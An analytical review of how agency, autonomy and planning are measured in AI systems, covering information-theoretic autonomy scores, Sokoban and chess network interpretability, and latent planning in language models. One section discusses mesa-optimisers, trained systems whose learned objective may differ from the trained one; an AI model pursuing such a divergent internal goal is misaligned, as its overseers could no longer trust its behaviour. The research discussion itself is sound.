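Abel and colleagues take their four conditions for agency from *Defining Agency*, in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde list three: individuality, interactional asymmetry (being an active source of what passes between system and environment) and normativity. The original version is stricter because the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to do so, and its norms must be its own.

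Their examples show how a system can fail each of the three conditions. A gas in a container has no individuality, since only the container holds it together. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth serves its needs, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

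A state-transition table helps more with some of these conditions than with others. Someone has to assign variables to the system before making the table, so a table for a clock does not establish that the clock is an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues say that what belongs to a clock "as a clock" depends on an observer who uses it to tell the time. By contrast, a detailed enough table of a cell's chemistry would show that reactions build the membrane and that the membrane keeps the reactions going. This table would have to cover both sides of the membrane.

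Barandiaran and colleagues identify the source of an action by looking for moments when the system changes the conditions of its own interaction with the environment. The energy supply is not a reliable guide, because a gliding bird steers while the wind supplies most of the energy. Nor is whatever best predicts the movement, because a diver and a person who falls off the same cliff follow almost the same path, and gravity dominates both. The diver's muscles, however, end the contact with the ground before gravity takes over. A table that includes the muscles and the ground would contain the difference between diving and falling, because changing the state of the muscles would change whether the fall happens. Environments sometimes change such conditions too, for instance when a cliff edge crumbles, so the asymmetry between system and environment depends on which one changes them systematically.

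Norms are the hardest to find in a table of state transitions. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey gravity, an agent can fail by its own standards, but the table doesn't mark any transition as a failure. Barandiaran and colleagues ground norms in survival. Some of a cell's states lead to its breakdown, and a complete table shows which ones, so an observer can work out what the cell must do to persist. This gives the observer a norm only if they accept that the cell ought to persist, which is consistent with the view of Abel and colleagues that such judgments depend on the observer.

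### How many bits come from the system itself?

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a measure of the third sense of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). It uses the bit as its unit of uncertainty, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a certain outcome carries none. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n) = H(S_{n+1} \mid E_n) - H(S_{n+1} \mid S_n, E_n)$$

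Here $S_n$ is the system's state at step $n$, $E_n$ is the state of its environment, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The first term is large if the environment does not determine what the system does next. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this part non-heteronomy, meaning freedom from outside control. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the system's present state is also known, because pure chance is not self-determination.

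An example system stores one bit and receives a random input bit at each step. Its state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of the current input. The table gives the score, in bits, for four rules.

| Rule for the next state | Uncertainty if the input is known | Uncertainty if input and state are known | Score $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
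| Flip the state if the input is 1, otherwise keep it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always flip the state | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copying system's state comes entirely from outside. Nothing outside controls the coin, but it does not control itself either. The third rule is the logical operation exclusive-or, and the fourth is a clock with two positions.

The thermostat whose heater stays as it was in the middle band falls between these. Suppose its sensor reads cold, middling or warm with equal probability at each step, regardless of what came before. Two times in three, the reading determines whether the heater runs. Otherwise the heater keeps its previous state, which is equally likely to be on or off. The score is therefore $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}$ of a bit. A thermostat with a single threshold has no middle band and scores zero.

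### Who gets the credit?

The measure works best when the system cannot influence its environment. Suppose the clock switches a lamp on and off as it ticks, and an observer counts the lamp as part of the environment. Anyone who sees the lamp can predict the clock's next position, so the score falls from 1 to 0, although the clock controls the lamp and the lamp does nothing to the clock. When a system has full control over its environment, *Autonomy* recommends leaving the environment out and using

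$$A^{*} = I(S_{n+1}; S_n)$$

This restores the clock's one bit of autonomy. However, the record of the lamp and the clock would look the same if the lamp drove the clock, so the record alone is not enough to choose the right formula. An experimenter can settle the question by setting the clock to the opposite position without touching the lamp, then checking whether the clock's next position depends on its own position or on the lamp. Bertschinger and his co-authors use this principle to define a causal version of their measure for systems whose interactions are known. A state-transition table has the information this version needs, because it lists the next state even for combinations that never occur in normal running.

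Exclusive-or remains a problem even for the causal version. *The Information Theory of Individuality* splits everything that the system and its environment jointly tell us about the next state in two ways:

$$I(S_{n+1}; S_n, E_n) = A^{*} + I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n) = A + I(S_{n+1}; E_n)$$

For the exclusive-or system, the total is 1 bit. The first split, $0 + 1$, assigns the whole bit to the environment, and the second, $1 + 0$, assigns it to the system. Neither the current state nor the input alone gives any information about the next state, so no way of dividing the bit between them is more correct than another. The score of 1 is also a poor measure of independence, because someone who can see the system's state and choose its input can put it in any state they like, which nobody can do to the clock.

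The neuroscientist Anil Seth's version of the measure uses recorded time series instead of a table. It fits one equation that predicts a system's next value from the past of its environment, and another that also uses the system's own past. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first equation's error variance to the second's. If adding the system's own past halves the variance, the score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Barandiaran and colleagues cite Seth's work among statistical methods that typically assume the data's pattern is steady over time and only weakly non-linear. Exclusive-or violates the second assumption. Seth's equations are linear, and no linear equation can predict exclusive-or from a random input, so a system that scores 1 bit from its table would score 0 from its time series.

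### What the clock's score shows

The clock gets the highest possible score for a one-bit system although it pursues no goal. Its score reflects memory, because the clock's state preserves information about its position that someone who sees only the input does not have. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a later summary with the same title, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems.

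Much of the information a system stores came from its environment, so the full version of the measure uses the environment's history as well as its present state. An observer who knows the thermostat's last two readings is unsure about the heater only if both were middling, which lowers the score to $\tfrac{1}{9}$ of a bit. With three readings, the score falls to $\tfrac{1}{27}$ of a bit, because the heater's state depends only on the last cold or warm reading. The clock's score stays at one bit however many random inputs the observer knows, but it drops to zero if the history goes back far enough to include the person setting the clock.

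*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) tested several such measures on small neural networks with at most four internal units each. The networks evolved in simulation to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. The symbols had a fixed meaning in one condition, but in the other two their meaning varied from trial to trial, so a network could do well by working out the meaning and remembering it. Each condition had 50 runs of evolution, and 97 of the 150 final networks completed every path.

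When four steps of sensor history were taken into account, the successful networks scored close to 0 bits if the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit if the meanings varied. Albantakis thinks this bit probably records which symbol means left, in which case it came from the environment and might disappear with a longer history. With a long enough history, the measure may detect only random noise inside the system. She argues against discounting memory altogether, since memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings. That is reasonable, but it makes the length of the history part of the definition, and the transition table doesn't determine how long it should be.

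The causal version of the measure varied considerably among networks that succeeded at the same task. Another causal measure, which estimates how much a network's internal units cause its movements, did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. Two systems can therefore perform equally well but differ in autonomy, and which one ranks higher can depend on the measure used.

The score also depends on the size of the time step. If an observer scores the stone game once per move, the lookup table and the search program both get zero, because the pile alone determines the move. If the observer scores each step of the computation, the search program gets more than zero, because no new input arrives while it works through the possible replies. But a program that reads down a stored list to find the right entry also gets more than zero, so a high score is not a sign of planning.

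The measure also does not find a system's boundary. *The Information Theory of Individuality* suggests extending the boundary as long as each added part raises the score, and proves that adding a part never lowers it. But adding an unrelated clock to the copying system raises the score from 0 to 1 bit, so the procedure would treat the two as one individual. Some related measures have this problem too. Albantakis notes that they give similar results for several independent modules and for one unified system.

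### Information that keeps a system going

The clock's bit does not affect what happens to the clock. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert propose a test for information that does affect what happens to the system that has it. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its existence. A system maintains its existence if it stays in a low-entropy state, meaning a narrow and orderly range of conditions. To test for necessity, they imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment and asking how much less able the system then is to stay in that range.

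Setting a clock at random scrambles the relation between its reading and the time of day, but the clock runs as well as before, so its information about the time is not semantic. Scrambling the match between a bacterium's internal chemistry and the food around it would make it swim the wrong way, and it might starve. The test therefore separates two systems that the autonomy measure could rank together, and it puts Barandiaran and his co-authors' third condition in a calculable form.

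It is less useful for their second condition. The position of a kitten lying against its mother carries information about where she is, and scrambling this information would leave the kitten in the cold. The information helps the kitten survive even if the mother did all the moving.

The result for a language model depends on the time span and on what the observer counts as the environment. Within a conversation, the model's stored weights persist whether its answer is right or wrong, so its information about the user's question contributes nothing to its persistence. Over several months, a company might withdraw a model that answers badly. The same information would then help the model persist, provided the observer counts the company's decision as part of the environment.

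### Does agency require rules that change?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues look for a requirement for agency in how a system transforms its input. They describe three classes, where $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the output and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise.

| Class | Rule | What it means | Examples from the paper |
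|---|---|---|---|
| I | $R_t = \alpha_t I_t + \varepsilon_t$ | scales the input, without memory | resistors, on/off thermostats |
| II | $R_t = T[I_t] + \varepsilon_t$ | changes the input by a fixed rule, and may use memory | electronic filters, "Bang Bang" thermostats |
| III | $R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t$, with $T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$ | each output can alter the rule for the next input | recurrent neural networks, biological neural networks |

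They propose Class III as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency. They also want the classes to describe the system itself, whatever it is made of.

Thermostats appear in both lower classes. A "bang-bang" controller switches fully on or off, as does an on/off thermostat. The paper may mean that the Class II thermostat has a middle band and so needs memory, like the one that scores a third of a bit. But even a thermostat with a single threshold fits Class I badly. In Class I, anyone who knows the rule can recover the input from the output, apart from noise. If a heater is on, the room could be at 10 degrees or 15. The paper also lists thresholding as something a Class II rule can do. In its simulation of a Class I thermostat, a timer switches the device between two levels regardless of the input, so the simulated thermostat doesn't regulate anything.

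The distinction between Classes II and III is even less secure. The exclusive-or system seems to belong in Class II because it has one bit of memory and a fixed rule, but it can also be described as having two rules, "copy the input" and "reverse the input". It copies the next input if the output is 0 and reverses it if the output is 1. Each output therefore selects the rule for the next step, as the Class III equations require. Both descriptions have the same state-transition table. A change of state and a change of rule look the same in such a table, because it has an entry for every state and those entries never change.

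Kagan and colleagues illustrate the difference with memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. They place the ordinary memristor in Class II because fixed equations govern its internal state. Their Class III version has two more quantities that slowly adjust its sensitivity and baseline, but fixed equations govern those too. As the researchers raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value while the Class III version's rose. This is good evidence that the Class III version adapts on a slower timescale, but that is a difference of degree and so a weaker basis for a sharp boundary around possible agents.

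The paper does not discuss language models. A language model with frozen weights could belong in Class II or Class III, for the same reason that it could pass or fail Kenton and his colleagues' causal test. If the whole conversation counts as one input, the model belongs in Class II. If each message counts as a new input, the model's earlier outputs change how it treats later inputs, as Class III requires. The paper's examples favour the second reading. A recurrent network also feeds its earlier activity into its next step, normally with frozen weights, so if it belongs in Class III, there is little reason to exclude a language model in conversation.

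The autonomy measure also depends on whether the text counts as part of the system. Frozen weights never change, so on their own they score zero. The weights together with the growing text can score well above zero, because the text so far largely determines what comes next as the model writes its reply. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, but they give no rule for deciding whether the text belongs to the system. In a deployed program, the orchestration code determines how much earlier text returns to the model and whether the model can keep notes for later conversations. Two programs built on the same frozen model could therefore fall into different classes, and an evaluator could find the difference by reading the code that Cihon and colleagues inspect, but not by reading the weights.

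## What shows that a game-playing network plans?

Games are a good place to look for better evidence of planning than a high autonomy score, which does not show that a system plans. Researchers know the rules of a game exactly and can compare a network's supposed plan with the moves it then makes.

### Three definitions of planning

The strictest definition requires a search over an explicit world model. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, has the rules of the game and a separate procedure that uses them to try out lines of play. MuZero learns its own model of the game but searches it in the same way. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list four components of a search algorithm:

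- a representation of states
- a transition model, which gives the state that each action leads to
- a heuristic, which decides which states to explore next
- a value function, which chooses between the plans found

The search program for the stone game has all four components. Its states are pile sizes, its transition model subtracts one or two stones, its heuristic is to try every move, and its value function checks who took the last stone.

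This definition works well for programs that people wrote, because someone can find the model and the search in the code. A trained network has no parts labelled this way. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) also ask whether a network plans if it has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They prefer to define planning by its effects on behaviour. A planner should generalise to unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data, and perform better when it has more time to compute.

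Bush and colleagues also look inside the system, but they do not require an explicit model. Their three conditions are that the system forms plans, evaluates them and acts under their influence. They note that their view is close to the usual one in classical AI, where a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

### How a habit can look like a plan

Neuroscientists have tried to detect planning from choices alone using the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave this task to 17 volunteers in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). On each trial, a volunteer first chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. The volunteer then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly over time.

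Suppose the volunteer has just chosen A. The table shows how the result should affect their next choice between A and B, depending on whether they rely on each option's past rewards or on a model of where each option leads.

| Result of choosing A | Past payoffs favour | A model of the task favours |
|---|---|---|
| usual move to *a*, reward | A | A |
| rare move to *b*, reward | A | B |
| usual move to *a*, no reward | B | B |
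| rare move to *b*, no reward | B | A |

The rare moves distinguish the two strategies. A reward in *b* is a reason to return there, and B is the better way to do so. The volunteers' choices showed both patterns. In the best-fitting model, past payoffs had a median weight of 61% and the model of the task had 39%.

But a habit can also produce the planner's pattern. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a simpler version of the task in which the usual move happens 80% of the time. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap from time to time. When *a* is the better state, choosing A leads to a reward with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and choosing B with probability 0.32. One simulated player learned a fixed response to each combination of state and outcome. The best responses are to choose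 A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B otherwise. These choices match the planner's column in every row, although the player never considers where A and B lead. Two standard analyses of the task would classify this player as a planner.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy in which the task occasionally reverses which option usually leads to which state. With the numbers above, a player that keeps choosing A after rewards in *a* would then win only 32% of the time while *a* is the better state. A planner that has noticed the reversal would choose B and win 68%. This resembles the causal test of agency, since it changes what the actions do. But, as with the devaluation test, a larger set of stored responses could pass this test if it also took account of recent moves between states.

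### Sokoban and thinking time

Most of the evidence from inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. If the board can be any size, Sokoban is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

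Guez and colleagues designed the network that later researchers studied, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, so each square has 32 numbers in every layer. The network updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. It runs through its layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move. Its training is model-free, meaning it learns from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

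Guez and colleagues found all three of their behavioural signs of planning. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a medium-difficulty level, it solved about 5% more levels, while a plainer recurrent network did not improve.

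The gain from waiting is hard to interpret as a measure of planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban (2024)* reports that the gain appeared in a similar network within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The network probably no longer needed the extra time on medium levels, which would not mean that it planned less. Extra time could also help a network that does not plan, if its calculations take several passes to settle.

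### Probing, watching and intervening

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network that solved 97.3% of new levels from the easiest set, and looked for a plan in its activations. They guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either is labelled "never" if the player doesn't make that move again. Because the labels depend on later moves, the researchers could assign them only after each game had ended.

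They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 numbers at a single square. They scored the probes by F1, which combines how many of a probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe. For box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, but they had little chance because they were given only one square. In a fairer comparison, probes that used a patch of nine squares scored about 0.4 from the raw board and between 0.93 and 0.94 from the middle layer. Even nine squares often leave out the target, so this comparison shows that the network brings information from elsewhere on the board to each square, though not how it produces that information.

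The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of future moves, such as the one it will make three steps from now. Probes for this did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be a map of arrows on the board that doesn't specify which path the player will follow first. This doesn't quite match the paper's definition of a plan as a sequence of actions.

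The researchers made the network stand still for five steps and read its arrows after each of the 15 passes through its layers to see how plans formed. The arrows predicted its later moves better over the passes. In individual levels, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route that would not work, and then a longer one replaced it. These are chosen examples, so they do not show how often the network corrects its plans.

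The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers built levels in which either the player or a box could take a short route or a long one, and the network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for the short route and an arrow direction to those for the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added directions from probes with random weights. Each figure below is the success rate over 200 levels, averaged over five probes.

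| Layer changed | Player, trained probe | Player, random probe | Box, trained probe | Box, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked too, perhaps because any strong disturbance can stop the network from taking the short route. Their success varied greatly from one probe to another. The box result in layer 3 is the clearest, since random directions almost never produced it.

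### How the weights build a plan

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of a different DRC network, from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and found that much of its plan can be read without probes. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the player will later push a box to the right from there. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels of this kind. The other 37 include channels that hold only the next move, channels that mark targets and boxes, and 21 they could not interpret.

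Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore represent that one box will soon move right across a square and that another will later move down across the same square.

To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To control for group size, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored information that matters for solving levels, though the 10.5% drop shows that the other channels hold some.

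They also edited channels to make the network choose a different move, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| box paths | 86.3% |
| box paths, using a probe | 82.5% |
| player paths | 53.2% |
| player paths, using a probe | 20.7% |

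The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because changing a stored next move would work even in a network that never looked further ahead. The scores for paths are more relevant. Player paths scored lower partly because they affect the next move only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers also included cases where the player was pushing one. The probes scored lower than the channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

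The paths come from kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square to combine the numbers around it. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 6, so the player must push the box to the right from squares 1 to 5. In simplified form, the process works like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the board's contents activate the box-right channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target.
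2. A forward kernel extends the path from the box to square 2, and a backward kernel extends it from the target to square 4.
3. The next update fills in square 3, and the path is complete.

Other kernels turn corners by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights, so paths go straight where they can.

Obstacles produce negative numbers, and the kernels that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it. This erases the last few squares and lets another route develop. In one level, a path ran into a wall, retreated and then went around it. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network tried to plan through the wall. Across cases of retreat from 512 levels, the same change prevented the retreat 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other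 uses.

If a box could leave a square in two directions, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found similar path channels and kernels in four other networks they had trained from different random starting weights.

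This account also explains why the network can fail on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 ones it trained on, and suggests a fix. On these larger boards, its path activity fades after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers scaled up the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend paths, the network solved a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, so 1.2 is probably correct. No comparable change would make a lookup table for small boards work on large ones.

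### A plan can influence a network without deciding its move

The Sokoban results are strong evidence that the network forms plans and that these plans influence what it does, but later work on chess shows that influence is weaker than control. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported that the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead even without the engine's usual search. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, the network's activity at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position.

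Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but chose a different one in its final output. By the same criteria, 23,601 puzzles counted as solved.

The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting a single connection that carried information back from the third move to the first reduced this to 1.0%. The plan was therefore influencing the network, but something else outweighed it. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, a separate output that estimates the network's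 chance of winning was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour safe play, because 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice and the network usually made a quiet move instead. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but does not settle it. In a more general set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward attacking play, so making the network more aggressive can help even when it has no hidden solution.

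A network can therefore meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions and still make a different move from the one it planned. To predict its move, an observer needs to know how much the plan affects the output compared with everything else.

### Does the Sokoban network evaluate its plans?

Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. Bush and colleagues' best evidence comes from 200 levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The network solved none of these levels when it moved straight away, but solved the vast majority when it had time to compute before moving. The board did not change during the wait, so a fixed response to the board cannot explain the difference. Adding an arrow for the player's later step into the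 corridor could also let the network solve these levels without waiting. This suggests that the network avoids pushing the near box onto its target when its plan extends far enough to conflict with that push.

The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues describe show how the network can predict consequences. A kernel that shifts activity one square to the right represents the effect of pushing a box right, and the negative numbers at walls represent impossible pushes. Together they form part of a transition model, although nobody built one into the network.

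It is less clear whether the network compares the merits of two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares from a box to its target. They set the network's activations so that all but two squares of each route were already drawn. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one, because its activity was stronger. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. Training penalises every step, but path activity does not measure length. The network usually takes short routes because they are the first to connect.

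Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, has the same feature. It explores everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on, and returns the first route that reaches the goal. It finds shortest routes without comparing their lengths, and if someone gave it two half-finished routes, it would complete the one with fewer moves left. The Sokoban network evaluates plans in the sense that it predicts reasonably well whether a plan will reach the goal. The longer-route test is evidence that it does not work out how good each successful plan would be and choose the best.

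Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan unnecessarily.

### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Mesa-optimisers matter for safety because the objective a system learns may differ from the one its training rewarded.

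Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser more loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and say that their network shows such systems exist. They argue that path activity is partly a measure of value. Targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, which spreads along the paths, and the network picks the stronger path. These values differ from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step, but the researchers consider the difference harmless.

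The same facts can support calling the process a learned heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works. A single line of code sets the goal in the stone game's search program, but nobody has found an equivalent in the Sokoban network. The kernels that start paths draw the network to targets, and the speed at which other kernels extend those paths makes it favour short routes. Its selection method also has biases unrelated to the goal, such as choosing "down" over "right" when two routes are equal.

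The process is better described as a search for workable routes, with a crude way of choosing between them, than as a "heuristic" in the sense of a collection of board patterns with a move attached to each. Such a collection would not explain why the network's plans improve while it stands still, or how changing the strength of a few kernels lets it solve a far larger board. This search makes the network a mesa-optimiser in the looser sense. Under the 2019 definition, it is one only if an objective spread across many channels and kernels counts as explicitly represented.

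## What shows that a language model plans ahead?

Researchers can use rhyme to look for planning in a language model, much as they can look for planned moves in a model that plays a board game. The second line of a couplet has to end in a rhyme with the first, so the model must either prepare the rhyme in advance or find one when it reaches the end of the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

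Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find that it improvised. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the original line from the fourth word on. They traced the computation back from the original fourth word, "like", and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

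The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which reads naturally but doesn't rhyme. One "rabbit" injection led to a line ending in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as well as the word.

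These results show that latent planning can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Training a probe to read the coming word from a model's activations would be a simpler test for planning, but it would prove little. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain why in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the model only has to add two each time.

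Stories raise the same problem, because what has already happened helps predict what will happen next. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. They divided the stories into events and classified each event by whether it changed a character, a relationship or the world of the story. At the end of each event, probes predicted the kinds of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how common each kind was. But compared with predictors trained on the text written so far, the probes were clearly better only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore have come from the story up to that point.

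Even when a model uses stored information later, it may not have stored it for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later word, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and this happens to help later too.

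Wu and colleagues tested whether language models prepare for later words by changing how the models are trained. In ordinary training, errors on later words also adjust what the model computes at earlier positions. "Myopic" training blocks those adjustments, so the model isn't trained to prepare. If it still performs as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough, meaning that what the model computes to predict the next word also helps it predict later ones.

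The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model receives a random number at each step. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but sometimes it must apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. It has too few layers to compute all ten values well at once, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. When the model had to produce the sum 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. On ordinary text, myopic training made little difference to a model the size of GPT-2, but the difference was no longer negligible for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

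*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learned because it is useful at one position can also appear at positions where it is useless. The paper tests this on a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and also represents squares that don't affect the next move. Sharing weights contributed between 2.9 and 9.9 (in the paper's units) to how well the network represented those squares, and pre-caching contributed between 0.6 and 3.1. A model can therefore hold information about the future even if training did not favor storing it for later use.

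These studies explain how training produced the information. Whether a model plans also depends on how it uses that information as it writes, and testing this requires interventions.

### Two definitions

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at some point after the next token.
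2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context that makes the word or concept fit.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also set two conditions, but tie them more closely to a procedure. They use features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. A feature meets the first condition, future-token encoding, if the future token is among the $K$ tokens it promotes most strongly. To test the second condition, precursor influence, the researchers subtract some multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's direction at an earlier position and let the model continue from there. This must have three effects:

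1. The token under study changes.
2. At least one token between it and the planned token changes.
3. The planned token disappears from the output.

Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs information about the noun that follows. They contrast this with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and suppressing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called.

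The table shows how both definitions apply to these examples and the couplet, assuming that each word is one token and that the features behave as described.

| If researchers suppress the feature for the last word | "like a starving rabbit" | "an accountant" | "Texas is Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the last word disappear? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does an earlier word change? | "like" becomes "a" | "an" becomes "a" | no |
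| Does a word between those two change? | yes | there is none | there is none |
| Hanna and Ameisen | planning | planning | not planning |
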